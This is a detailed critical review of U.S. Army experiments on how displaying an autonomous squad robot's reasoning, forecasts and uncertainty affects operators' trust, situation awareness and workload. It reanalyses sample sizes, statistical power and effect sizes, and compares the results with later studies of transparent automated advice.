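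The second scale, unlike the first, was about the robot, and the change in its scores did not differ significantly between groups. The differences were in the same direction as on the first scale, with scores rising 3.8 points in group 2 and falling by less than one point in the others. This weakly supports the first result.

The groups also differed before the experiment began. On the automation scale, group 3 scored 6.9 points higher than group 1 before the task and 7.4 points higher afterwards, so almost all of its lead did not come from the display. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between groups, but chance differences of this size are unsurprising with 15 people in each group.

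The same caution applies to the third trust questionnaire, which asked separately about the four jobs a machine can do. Group 1 gave the lowest ratings for all four. For carrying out actions, for example, it averaged 1.65, compared with 2.59 in group 2 and 2.60 in group 3. The researchers counted this as partial support for the idea that transparency raises trust. But participants completed the questionnaire only at the end, and the researchers did not report a significance test for these scores. Group 1 had also been eight to ten points less trusting than the other groups on the earlier robot scale, when participants had seen only a picture.

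Adjusting for individual differences does not make the finding convincing either. The researchers adjusted the automation scores for gaming experience, attentional control, mental rotation (the ability to turn shapes in one's head) and two measures of working memory. Adjusting for gaming experience strengthened the result most, lowering the p-value from 0.045 to 0.018. But these were five adjustments to one borderline result, and none of them produced a significant difference between displays in the level of trust.

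Boyce and colleagues suggest that participants found a display with extra information more trustworthy than one with minimal information, but less trustworthy than one with only what they felt they needed. That would explain why trust was highest in group 2. The second experiment did not repeat this pattern. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that trust in that experiment was highest with a display that included projections.

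### Why 15 people per group settle so little

Group 2 rated its display eight points more usable than group 3 did. If that gap is real, forecasts made the display noticeably worse to use, which would matter to a designer. The probability that an experiment of this size would detect such a gap is called its power.

The standard deviations were 11.60 in group 2 and 18.05 in group 3, so the typical spread of scores within a group is

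√((11.60² + 18.05²) ÷ 2) ≈ 15.2

Dividing the gap by this spread gives a standardised effect of 8.0 ÷ 15.2 ≈ 0.527, which is medium-sized by convention. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one experiment to the next, is

15.2 × √(2 ÷ 15) ≈ 5.5 points

With two groups of 15, a gap has to be at least 11.3 points, or about 2.05 standard errors, to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true gap were eight points, an experiment like this one would find a significant difference only about 29 percent of the time, and the measured gap would then be at least 40 percent too large.

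Researchers usually aim for a power of 80 percent. The number of people this requires in each group is approximately

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.527² ≈ 57

The experiment had about a quarter of that. The 95 percent confidence interval for the forecast display's effect on usability runs from 19 points lower to three points higher, so the data don't show whether a designer should keep the forecasts.

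The workload results have the same weakness. Boyce and colleagues expected more information to increase workload, but found no significant difference in the quick ratings during the scenarios or in the NASA-TLX ratings after them. In the published NASA-TLX analysis, they tested whether the displays produced different patterns across the six scales. A test of the overall scores, calculated from the published means, also shows no significant difference (p ≈ 0.78). Yet the confidence interval for the difference between groups 3 and 1 runs from nine points less work to 16 points more on a 100-point scale. A 16-point increase would be a serious burden for someone who also has to watch for snipers.

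*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), a later experiment with about 190 participants, found a significant workload difference of 4.6 points, with lower workload on the more transparent display. Groups 2 and 3 in the ASM experiment differed by 4.2 points in the opposite direction, but that experiment had fewer participants, and the difference doesn't support a conclusion.

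Later work has not settled how transparency affects trust. In the 2023 experiment, transparency had no effect on trust, while reliability had a large one. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that greater transparency increased trust and perceived usability and reduced workload. Neither result shows what a larger ASM experiment would have found, but both give reason to doubt that more information must mean more work.

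Boyce and colleagues named the sample size as the study's largest limitation and wrote that the results would serve better as a pilot study. They suggested having every participant use every display, so that differences between people would not blur the comparison, and the second experiment did this. But they also wrote that the lack of differences in the results had "demonstrated" that designers can add information about an agent's reasoning without affecting people's understanding of the situation. The experiment was too small to demonstrate this, because it would probably have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

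### Which parts of the display did people find useful?

At the end, the researchers asked participants which objects in the interface they had used or found useful. Participants could name more than one.

| Object | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current status icons | 14 | 5 | 12 |
| Zones | Not shown | 11 | 3 |
| Uncertainty markings on zones | Not shown | Not shown | 0 |
| Predicted status icons | Not shown | Not shown | 0 |

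A few people also named the robot's own icon or the route markers. Nobody in group 3 named the forecasts or the uncertainty markings, which only group 3 had. Mentions of the zones dropped from 11 in group 2 to three in group 3, although both groups had the same zones and answered the same questions about them. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments. This is one of the clearer contrasts in the data, and it comes from a question the researchers treated as a follow-up.

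Boyce and colleagues concluded that group 3 had "reverted back to baseline", relying on the same plain status icons as group 1. They had seen something similar in unpublished work on route planning, where people with a lot of information also relied on the basics. This interpretation is plausible and suggests that a crowded display can make people ignore information they would otherwise use.

But the probe scores don't fit well with the idea that group 3 went back to the status icons. Group 3 scored 0.89, 0.81 and 0.79 on the three questions about hazards and causes, close to group 2's 0.88, 0.79 and 0.86. People looking only at the icons would not have known how many hazard zones were on the map, so group 3 was still reading the zones, whatever its members remembered or valued afterwards. No question required the forecasts, so participants had little reason to look at them. Nobody named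 the forecasts, but they might still be useful to someone who had to plan ahead.

### Do the 2015 conference papers add independent evidence?

The same four researchers also published two conference papers in 2015. In the first, presented in March, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) reported that participants who received more transparency information trusted the robot more (*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust*). In the other, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2015) reported well-calibrated trust without excess workload, but no improvement in situation awareness (*The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction*).

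These papers are probably further reports on the same 45 people. Both abstracts describe three levels of transparency information, and the March paper also compares trust before and after watching the robot. The technical report covers research up to the end of February 2015, just before the March conference. However, neither abstract gives the number of participants, and the second places the robot in "simulated urban environments", a phrase the technical report does not use for its maps. Counting the papers as replications would be a mistake until someone establishes that the participants were different.

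If the abstracts and the technical report describe the same experiment, they differ in important ways. The March abstract suggests that trust rose with the amount of information, but the report found a rise only in the group that saw reasons without forecasts. The final scores on the automation scale, 52.7, 60.7 and 60.1, fit the abstract a little better because both groups with extra information ended above group 1, but comparing only final scores doesn't account for how far apart the groups started.

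Both abstracts also claim that the display helped people calibrate their trust. The technical report's results can't support this, because the researchers did not compare people's trust with the robot's reliability.

The second abstract is more reliable on situation awareness because it states that more transparency information did not help. The technical report's abstract reports no significant differences on the probes, but still concludes that the research demonstrates the potential of such displays to improve "Soldier trust and situation awareness".

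A later review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), identified five studies that had varied transparency and measured its effects on people. It did not include the first ASM experiment among them, although it cited one of the conference papers. Of the five, only the second ASM experiment had measured situation awareness.

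## What changed when people also had to watch for threats?

In the second experiment, participants looked for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of the robot. They answered questions about the robot's reasons and its future better, and trusted it more, when the display included forecasts. Showing only the reasons did not significantly improve results, and marking the forecasts as uncertain had no measurable further effect.

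The first experiment had found no such benefit from forecasts, but the difference can't be attributed to the threats. Every participant had both tasks throughout, so there was no threat-free condition for comparison. The researchers had also redesigned the display, added questions about the future and had each person use every version. Any of these changes could have revealed an effect that the first experiment missed.

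### The task and the four displays

The 60 participants followed the robot on its display as it travelled a route with obstacles, and they also watched the environment for threats. Selkowitz and colleagues call this a dual monitoring task. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments on transparency, describes monitoring the robot as the primary task in the ASM studies and watching for threats as the secondary one. A soldier on patrol would presumably put threats first and give the display less attention than these participants did.

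When the robot met an obstacle, it reacted, for example by going round it, and the simulation paused for SAGAT-style questions. According to Bhaskara, these covered the robot's status (level 1 situation awareness), its reasoning (level 2) and the projected outcomes of its action (level 3). This was the project's first test of whether forecasts help people anticipate outcomes.

The pauses were predictable, unlike those in Endsley's technique, and this made the questions easier. A participant could learn that an obstacle meant questions were coming, and study the display as soon as the obstacle appeared.

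Each person used all four displays. The last column returns to the example of the ditch.

| Display | What it added | What a participant could see at the ditch |
|---|---|---|
| SAT 1 | Camera view, map, location, resource levels, current goal, detected events and the robot's assessment of the squad | The robot is turning left to go round |
| SAT 1+2 | The motivator | It is doing so to save resources |
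| SAT 1+2+3 | Predicted outcomes, including resource use and arrival time | It will lose some charge and arrive late |
| SAT 1+2+3+U | Marks showing doubt about the size of a loss or the position of a hazard | It may lose more charge than that |

There is some doubt about whether the SAT 1 display left out the robot's reasons. The research team's 2018 review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, lists "the current highest influence on its reasoning" as part of SAT 1. That sounds very like a motivator, which the same review assigns to SAT 1+2. Bhaskara's description of the basic display does not include this item. If SAT 1 did contain a reason, adding the motivator icon would have given people less new information.

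### Why it helps to test the same people four times

Some people are more observant than others. In the first experiment, separate groups used different displays, so these differences were mixed up with the effect of the display. When the same person uses two displays, the researcher can subtract one score from the other, which removes whatever is constant about that person.

The gain is large. Let σ be the spread of scores among people using the same display, and *r* the correlation between a person's scores on two displays. Splitting 60 people into four groups would put 15 in each, the same as in the first experiment. The standard errors for the difference between two displays are then:

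separate groups: σ × √(2 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.37σ

same people: σ × √(2 × (1 − *r*) ÷ 60) ≈ 0.13σ, if *r* = 0.5

Assuming a moderate correlation of 0.5 between a person's scores on different displays, the random error is 2.8 times smaller than it would be with separate groups of 15. Having 60 people use each display instead of 15 halves the error, and subtracting each person's score on one display from their score on another reduces it further. Separate groups would need 120 people per display, or 480 in all, to match this precision.

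The first experiment had only a 29 percent chance of detecting a true usability gap of eight points. With the same spread of scores, the second would have had about a 98 percent chance.

A drawback of testing the same people on more than one display is that they carry over what they learn from one to the next. Someone who has used SAT 1+2 has learned that the robot weighs time against resources, and may keep guessing its motives correctly after the motivator icon disappears. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the displays so that no version systematically benefited from coming last. This spreads the learning evenly but doesn't remove it, so the differences between displays are probably smaller than they would be if each person had used only one.

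### What the participants knew

The table combines the results in the 2018 review with those in the two papers' abstracts and the later reviews.

| Outcome | Result | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 SA (status) | No significant difference | Not given |
| Level 2 SA (reasons) | SAT 1+2+3 better than SAT 1+2 | Probably 0.061 |
| Level 3 SA (future) | SAT 1+2+3 better than SAT 1 and SAT 1+2 | Probably 0.066 |
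| Confidence in one's own SA | Measured, but no result in the abstracts or the 2018 review | Not given |
| Trust | SAT 1+2+3 higher than SAT 1 and SAT 1+2 | 0.097 |
| Workload | No significant difference | Not given |
| Perceived usability | No significant difference | Not given |
| "Cognitive processing" | Longer eye fixations as the displays showed more | Not given |
| Threat detection | No result in the abstracts or the 2018 review | Not given |

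The "probably" is there because it is unclear which awareness scores the two effect sizes describe. The 2018 review gives both 0.061 and 0.066 in a sentence about level 2, and gives none in the next sentence, about level 3. The most likely explanation is that 0.066 is the level 3 figure and was put in the wrong place. Alternatively, 0.061 could describe the overall difference in level 2 scores and 0.066 the comparison between two displays. Neither abstract by Selkowitz and colleagues gives effect sizes to check this against. The two numbers are so close that the benefit looks about the same size either way.

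Nor does the review include the test statistics, but they can be estimated. If the figures are partial eta squared, which is common for a design like this, and all 60 people are in the analysis, then

*F* = 59 × η² ÷ (1 − η²)

The *F* values work out to about 3.8 and 4.2 for awareness and 6.3 for trust, with p-values of roughly 0.01, 0.007 and 0.0004. Testing three levels of awareness raises the risk of a false positive, but both awareness effects would remain significant after a standard correction for that, and they are less fragile than the first experiment's finding on trust.

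By the usual rule of thumb, all three effects are medium-sized. Suppose that SAT 1 and SAT 1+2 scored the same, SAT 1+2+3 scored higher, and SAT 1+2+3+U fell halfway between. An effect of 0.061 or 0.066 would then mean that about 65 people in 100 did better with SAT 1+2+3 than with one of the plainer displays, compared with 50 by chance. For trust, the figure would be about 68 in 100. These are useful improvements, but roughly a third of people would still have done no better with the forecasts.

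The lack of a difference at level 1 is unsurprising, since all four displays showed the robot's status. The extra icons evidently did not draw enough attention away from it to have a measurable effect. This is mildly reassuring, because forecasts may have distracted people from the robot's current status in the first experiment.

The most regrettable gap in the table is the missing result for confidence. A person who is wrong about the robot but sure of being right will not look again. Selkowitz and colleagues list confidence among their measures, but they do not report in their abstract whether it rose or stayed level. Without that result, nobody can tell whether forecasts made people better at judging what they knew or only more confident.

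### One experiment, published twice

The 2016 conference paper and the 2017 journal article almost certainly report the same data. The four displays form six pairs, each compared on trust and on three levels of awareness, which makes 24 comparisons. Bhaskara's summary of the 2016 paper and the 2018 review's summary of the 2017 article list the same five as significant.

A new experiment would be unlikely to reproduce all five differences. Even if each were real and had an 80 percent chance of being detected again, all five would reappear only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, treating them as independent). The U.S. Army also counted the later experiment on reliability as the project's third, so only one experiment could have come between it and the first.

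The 2016 abstract does not give the number of participants, so the conference paper may cover only some of the 60. Either way, the two publications count as one piece of evidence. The journal article adds measures, mainly of confidence, usability and eye movements, but it is not a separate test of the finding on awareness.

### Did people understand the robot or read the answer off the screen?

The level 3 result has an obvious weakness because only people using SAT 1+2+3 had the robot's forecast in front of them until the simulation paused. If the display had just shown a battery with one red block, a participant asked what the detour would do to the battery could answer correctly by remembering the icon, without being able to work out the consequence.

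But if copying fully explained the effect, the effect should have been much bigger. Suppose each question offers three levels of severity, so a person who guesses is right a third of the time, while a person with the forecasts reads the blocks correctly 80 percent of the time. After five questions, nearly everyone would score higher with the forecasts, but only 65 people in 100 did. So either many people without forecasts could work out roughly what would happen, which is plausible when a robot is making a long detour, or many people with forecasts failed to take them in.

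The scores with SAT 1+2+3+U are also hard to reconcile with the copying explanation. That display contained the same forecasts, yet Bhaskara reports that its level 3 scores did not differ significantly from those of any other display. Perhaps the faint blocks made the right answer less clear. Participants who saw one solid block and one faint one could reasonably answer either "slight" or "moderate" when asked how much the robot would lose, and a scoring key might accept only one of them.

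The level 2 result is better evidence of understanding. SAT 1+2 and SAT 1+2+3 both showed the motivator, so both contained the answers to questions about the robot's reasons. People still answered those questions better when they also had the forecast. Seeing the forecast somehow helped them understand the reasons, or at least remember them.

The forecast may help by resolving the ambiguity of the motivator icon. A battery with two red blocks beside a clock shows much more clearly than the clock alone that the robot is using charge to save time. This is conjecture, but it is consistent with the motivator icon having so little effect by itself. Bhaskara found no other significant difference at level 2, so people who could see the robot's main reason did not do significantly better on questions about its reasoning than people who could not.

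This result casts doubt on the idea that a robot can make itself understood by displaying its reasons, but there are other possible explanations. SAT 1 may already have hinted at the reason, and participants who had used the fuller displays could have applied what they learned when using the plain one. The comparison with SAT 1 also makes the level 2 finding somewhat uncertain. Participants did better with SAT 1+2+3 than with SAT 1+2, but not significantly better than with SAT 1, which showed the least information. If forecasts deepen understanding, SAT 1+2+3 should have had a clear advantage over SAT 1 too.

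#### The researchers' case

In the 2018 review, the researchers conclude that a display supporting all three SAT levels helps people understand the robot's reasoning and predict its future better than one supporting only the first two. They also conclude that people used the added information effectively, without the extra workload that designers usually expect from a fuller screen.

The researchers have a reasonable answer to the objection about copying. Under the SAT model, the machine should do the predicting for the person. A soldier who reads on the screen that the supplies will be ten minutes late knows it just as well as one who has calculated the delay, and learns it with less effort. Participants also had to notice the forecast while watching for threats and remember it until the question came, which is closer to how the display is meant to be used than answering with nothing else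 to do.

This is convincing as long as the forecast is right. Understanding the robot's reasoning becomes important when the forecast is wrong, or when the situation changes in a way the robot has not noticed. The researchers stress such cases. In their example, a machine plans around three constraints, but the human knows, perhaps from an intelligence report, that one of them no longer matters. If the machine shows its reasoning, the human can tell it to ignore that constraint. Knowing the forecast would not be enough, because the person has to see how the forecast depends on the constraint.

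A question whose answer isn't on the screen could separate the two abilities. At the ditch, for instance, an experimenter could ask what the robot would do if the squad had to reach the rally point five minutes earlier. Someone who has only read the icons knows that the robot is saving resources and will arrive late, but someone who understands the trade-off can also say that it might now drive straight through. The reported question categories cover the robot's status, its reasoning and its projected outcomes, and include no such question.

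### Why trust rose with forecasts but not with uncertainty

Participants rated their trust on a modified version of the Jian scale. Bhaskara explains that the score was meant to capture "history-based" trust, which changes as a person deals with a machine over time. Trust was highest with SAT 1+2+3, significantly above SAT 1 and SAT 1+2. It dropped slightly, but not significantly, when the researchers added uncertainty.

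People who try four displays in a row can guess that the researchers expect the displays with more information to earn more trust, and may rate them higher to please the researchers. They can't as easily raise their awareness scores this way. Still, if participants were simply rewarding extra information, they should have given SAT 1+2+3+U their highest ratings, and they did not.

Forecasts may build trust because people can check them. If the robot predicts that it will lose one level of charge and then does, the participant sees that the prediction was correct. Failed predictions would lower trust in the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

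The results don't establish that the fourth display, SAT 1+2+3+U, had too much on it, though Bhaskara draws something like this conclusion, writing that too much transparency information "may overwhelm the operator". SAT 1+2+3 was significantly better than some of the plainer displays and SAT 1+2+3+U was not, but that does not make the two fuller displays significantly different from each other. The researchers compared them directly on trust and found no significant difference, and Bhaskara lists none on awareness. The scores are compatible with the added uncertainty information doing slight harm, no harm or even a little good.

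The researchers suggest, more modestly, that the extra nuance was not necessary for awareness in this particular task, and the evidence supports this explanation better. Participants could only watch, so they could not act on knowing that a forecast was doubtful.

Information about uncertainty can matter a good deal when people have a decision to make. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which participants chose between plans for a group of unmanned vehicles and could reject the plan that the software recommended. They rejected bad recommendations 67 percent of the time when the display included the software's reasons, and 81 percent of the time when it also included the software's uncertainty. Trust in the recommendations was also significantly higher with reasons and uncertainty than with the basic plan alone. The two experiments used very different displays, so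 the comparison is loose, but it suggests that watching a robot is a poor test of whether people benefit from knowing how uncertain it is.

Later summaries by the research team left out some of these distinctions. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency for human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) wrote that task performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent, citing the ASM as one of two projects that showed this. In the ASM experiment, however, it was participants' answers to questions about the robot that improved, and the improvement did not continue with the most transparent display. In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022) cite the 2016 paper for the general claim that more transparency better supports situation awareness. It would be fairer to say that adding forecasts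 to reasons helped, while adding reasons to basic status did not detectably help.

### Longer looks at the display, with no rise in reported workload

The researchers measured workload with the weighted form of the NASA Task Load Index. In this form, people also judge which of each pair of scales contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, so each scale gets a weight from 0 to 5, and

workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

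The workload scores did not differ significantly between displays. The first experiment had the same result, but its groups were small, so the result is more informative here. If the scores had a spread of about 15 points on the 100-point scale, an experiment in which 60 people each used every display would have had roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five or six points. A large rise in felt workload is therefore unlikely, though a small one could have gone undetected.

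The results differed for "cognitive processing", which was measured by eye-tracking. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an ASM experiment, clearly this one judging by the displays, in which fixations on the display lasted longer as transparency increased. A fixation is a pause when the eye rests on one spot and takes in detail. Researchers commonly interpret longer fixations as a sign that a person is processing more information or finding it harder to interpret.

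In their abstract, Selkowitz and colleagues group this increase with the gains in awareness and trust. Van de Merwe and colleagues count it as a rise in mental workload, one of only two they found in the 17 experiments they reviewed. Eye-tracking can't show which interpretation is right, because a person may stare at the display while absorbed in a useful forecast or while struggling to decode a faint red block. However, another experiment in the same review, on plans for several unmanned vehicles, used eye-tracking and found no difference in workload between levels of transparency.

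The longer fixations are compatible with the unchanged workload ratings. People rate the task as a whole, so a little extra reading on one small panel may not change their rating.

For a squad, the main problem with a longer look at the display would be what the person misses in the meantime, rather than the extra effort. Van de Merwe and colleagues also mention increased dwell time, the total time the eyes spend on an area. As an invented example, if a fuller display raised dwell time from 12 to 18 seconds in every minute, the time left for watching the surroundings would fall by an eighth, from 48 seconds to 42, and a soldier could lose that much without feeling any busier.

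The published results leave open whether the forecasts that improved participants' knowledge of the robot also caused them to miss threats. The threat-detection scores would show this, but they are missing from both abstracts and from the 2018 review. Van de Merwe and colleagues found only one experiment in which people merely monitored a machine and the researchers also reported performance. It showed no effect on awareness, workload or performance, which does not match the second ASM experiment, which did find an effect on awareness.

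## Does explaining its reasoning protect trust after the robot makes a mistake?

In the project's third experiment, participants trusted the robot less and expected it to be less reliable after they saw it make a mistake, whether or not its display revealed the logic behind its decisions. An unreliable robot deserves less trust, so this drop isn't necessarily a failure of the display. The published results don't show whether participants lowered their trust by the right amount.

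### A squad that was always right and a robot that was not

Wright and colleagues had participants watch the squad and its robot cross the training course while looking out for targets. The simulated soldiers always responded correctly to events along the course, but the robot sometimes misunderstood the situation and took the wrong action. As an invented example, the squad might take cover from a sniper while the robot mistakes the sudden halt for a rest stop and parks in the open.

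Every participant saw all four combinations of two reliability levels and two displays. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* gives the reliability levels as 67 and 100 percent, so the less reliable robot was wrong about one time in three. Both displays showed the robot's action, the reason for it and the expected outcome. The fuller display also showed the underlying logic, which is roughly what Cha and colleagues thought the motivator icon lacked.

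The plainer display therefore gave about as much explanation as SAT 1+2+3 in the second experiment. The comparison shows how more explanation affects people who already have some. Every participant saw the three icons, so it can't show whether the icons softened the effect of an error.

Participants could also spot most of the robot's errors without reading its display, by noticing that it was doing something different from the simulated soldiers in its squad. In the ditch example, a squad that can't see the ground ahead has no such clue that the robot's map is out of date. Explanations should help most with errors like that, and this experiment probably contained few of them.

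Neither the robot's reliability nor the extra logic significantly affected situation awareness, workload or target detection. The target detection result is useful because the abstracts of the second experiment don't include how well people spotted threats. The extra logic apparently didn't distract people much from the targets. But both displays included forecasts, so the result doesn't show whether forecasts cause people to miss threats. The abstract and the U.S. Army news release don't give the number of participants or any effect sizes, so it's hard to say how large a difference the experiment could have missed.

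### What happened after an error

According to the news release, participants who saw an error lowered their rating of how reliable the robot would be in future. The rating rose slowly if the robot then made no more errors. For the rest of the trials, however, these participants were less confident in their own ratings than people who had never seen an error. Showing the robot's reasoning did not prevent these effects.

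Every participant was supposed to watch both the reliable and the unreliable robot, so it is odd that some "never" saw an error. The comparison may use people who watched the reliable robot first, before they had seen it fail. It would then be less precise, because it would compare different people.

A perfectly rational observer would behave in much the same way. Suppose someone starts with no opinion of the robot and treats each event as an equally good test of it. A standard formula for this situation, Laplace's rule of succession, gives

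estimated reliability = (correct responses + 1) ÷ (events + 2)

The table compares an observer who sees the robot fail at the sixth event with one who sees no failures. The number after each ± is a standard deviation in percentage points, which measures how unsure the observer should be.

| Events so far | One error, at the sixth event | No errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% ± 12 | 86% ± 12 |
| 6 | 75% ± 14 | 88% ± 11 |
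| 12 | 86% ± 9 | 93% ± 7 |
| 24 | 92% ± 5 | 96% ± 4 |

The robot loses 11 points after the error and needs six correct responses in a row to regain them. Even after 24 events, the observer who saw the error has reason to be less sure of the robot than the one who saw a perfect record.

A sharp fall, a slow recovery and a lasting gap in confidence could therefore reflect either good calibration or an overreaction, though an overreaction would produce larger changes. If a robot is right 67 percent of the time, a participant whose rating settled near 67 percent was well calibrated, while a rating of 40 percent was too low and 85 percent too high. Wright and colleagues call the effect of errors "profound and lasting", but that describes how far the ratings moved, not how closely they matched the robot's actual accuracy.

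An overall trust rating could also miss the main benefit of an explanation. Suppose the display shows that the robot parked in the open because it misheard a shout. A participant who understands this should trust the robot less to interpret shouts, but about as much as before to handle ditches. Their overall rating might hardly change, even though their trust had become more selective.

### Trust in one job, and a poorer opinion of the robot

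The results hint at such selectivity. The team's questionnaire measured trust in the robot separately for four jobs. More transparency raised participants' trust in the robot to collect or filter information, but not to integrate information, make decisions or carry out actions. Julia Wright, who led the study, suggested that detailed information might offset some of the effects of unreliable automation for specific tasks.

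One significant result out of four is weak evidence for Wright's suggestion. If the extra logic had no effect on trust, four independent tests at the 5 percent level would still produce at least one significant result about 19 percent of the time. The suggestion also requires the extra logic to have helped when the robot was unreliable, but the release reports only that it helped in general. The 2023 article that gives the reliability levels mentions only an effect of reliability on trust in its summary of the experiment.

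Even if the effect is real, it may not be desirable. The robot failed because it misunderstood situations, and it may well have gathered the wrong information or filtered out the right information. If so, participants should have trusted it less to gather and filter information. The extra trust would make sense if the display showed that the robot had collected the right facts but drawn the wrong conclusion.

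In their 2022 follow-up report, Wright and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people trust an agent more when it is more transparent, but they don't mention that trust increased for only one job.

Participants also rated the unreliable robot as less animate, likable, intelligent and safe. These are four of the five qualities on the Godspeed questionnaire, and the fifth is how human the robot seems. The team used this questionnaire in its 2022 study to have people rate the robot on scales between pairs of opposites. Misreading a situation is evidence about a robot's intelligence but has little to do with its likability. The errors seem to have worsened people's general impression of the robot, and the trust ratings may partly reflect that impression rather than a judgment of what the robot could do.

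### Betting on a robot

Bets are harder to dismiss as general impressions, because a bad bet costs money. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 326 people watch videos of a robot arm meant to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants staked $2 on either the robot or a coin flip and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how the average score changed after people saw one failure.

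| Type of failure | What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Pushed the bottle instead of picking it up | −3.40 |
| Lapse | Moved towards the bottle, then froze | −2.46 |
| Mistake | Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Mistake | Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Mistake | Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

The evidence that these failures had different effects is weak (p = 0.068 after correction for multiple tests). People went back to betting on the robot after seeing it succeed, whatever the failure had been.

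The ASM's errors were mistakes in this sense, since the robot competently carried out the wrong plan. Mistakes did the least damage in the betting experiment, but the ASM's mistakes had a lasting effect, perhaps because people noticed them more. In the betting experiment, 42 percent of those who saw the thermos go into the trash thought the robot had succeeded. The ASM's errors stood out because the squad beside it was doing the right thing.

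Bets like these could have helped separate calibration from overreaction in the ASM experiment. Someone who has learned that the robot is right 67 percent of the time should rate it well below a perfect robot. But switching to the coin would be an overreaction, because the expected loss on a $2 stake is 66 cents with the robot and a dollar with the coin.

A bet covers all of the robot's decisions together, but a soldier has to judge each one separately. An experimenter could test this by giving participants a button to stop the robot from acting at each event. If seeing an error had made people more careful, they would press it mainly when the robot was about to make a mistake, whereas if it had only lowered their trust in the robot overall, they would press it about as often when the robot was right. Showing the underlying logic would have helped if people who saw it were better at telling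 right decisions from wrong ones, regardless of their answers on the trust questionnaire.

### Better decisions without higher trust

The 2023 experiment on automated advice, by Isabella Gegoff and colleagues, did measure decisions in this way. Each participant completed 120 missions, choosing between two unmanned vehicles with the help of a program that recommended one. The program was 65 percent reliable for half of the participants and 90 percent for the rest. The more transparent display showed how the program had calculated its scores, including which hazards it had taken into account. If the program had overlooked a thunderstorm, for example, the storm's symbol was missing from the graph.

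Transparency did not raise trust ratings, but it did improve people's decisions. With the less transparent display, people using the unreliable program were worse than those using the reliable one at accepting good advice while also correctly judging whether the program's information was accurate. With the more transparent display, the two groups did about equally well.

The more transparent display did not help people reject bad advice. When the reliable program recommended the wrong vehicle, participants caught the error 65 percent of the time with the more transparent display and 67 percent with the less transparent one. With the unreliable program and the more transparent display, they caught 76 percent of errors. People probably checked a program less closely when it was usually right, but the evidence is modest because the main analysis found no significant effect of reliability on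 how often people rejected bad advice. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of complacency in the Army's RoboLeader experiments, in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*.

More recent work with the same kind of task found similar results. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with a program that was right 80 percent of the time, and pooled them with four earlier ones. Across all six, greater transparency made people better at telling good recommendations from bad, but only because they accepted more good advice. They were no better at rejecting bad advice. Greater transparency also raised their trust and made them more inclined to agree with the program.

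More transparency has not reliably kept people from going along with wrong plans. This is worrying for a robot like the ASM, because a soldier who follows one may lead the squad into mortar fire.

Tatasciore and colleagues also let people choose whether to see the extra detail, much as Cha and colleagues had proposed for the ASM's logic. Participants asked for it on 41 percent of missions, and more often when they found the mission difficult. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display.

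The effect also depends on the kind of information shown. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested a program that was 75 percent reliable and found that showing people how its calculations worked improved their decisions, but showing its confidence did not. People can check a calculation against the map, but they can't check a confidence figure. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that additional information raised trust and lowered workload, but improved decisions only when the program also recommended a vehicle.

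### Forecasts from a robot that is wrong

Forecasts call for particular caution because they were what raised trust in the second ASM experiment. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) studied transparency in a program that helped people manage several unmanned vehicles. Jessie Chen concluded from that study, in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), that projections "may lead to over-trust in an unreliable agent".

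For example, if engineers have filled in the ditch but the robot's map still shows it, the display will show a detour, a ten-minute delay and one red block for the battery. The forecast may be correct, because the detour will take ten minutes. It looks like further support for the plan, but it depends on the same outdated map, so it provides no independent evidence that the detour is necessary.

The third ASM experiment could not detect whether forecasts make people more likely to accept the robot's mistakes, because both of its displays included forecasts. A direct test would compare SAT 1+2 with SAT 1+2+3 for a robot that is sometimes wrong, and count how often people go along with its mistakes. If forecasts made people accept more bad plans as well as more good ones, the rise in trust in the second experiment would look less like a benefit.

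Chen also noted that reliability may affect trust more than transparency does. The same slides list better trust calibration as a benefit of transparency. That is hard to reconcile with the warning about forecasts unless the benefit depends on what the display shows and how reliable the agent is.

### Explanations after the damage is done

Explanations may do more to help trust recover than to limit its initial fall. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time when the robot gave an explanation.

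This seems to contradict the ASM result, in which the extra logic did not restore trust. However, Webb and colleagues compared an explanation with none, while Wright and colleagues compared a long explanation with a shorter one. The robots had also behaved differently. A refusal can be the right decision, and an explanation lets the person see that. The ASM had made a mistake, which an honest account of its reasoning could only confirm.

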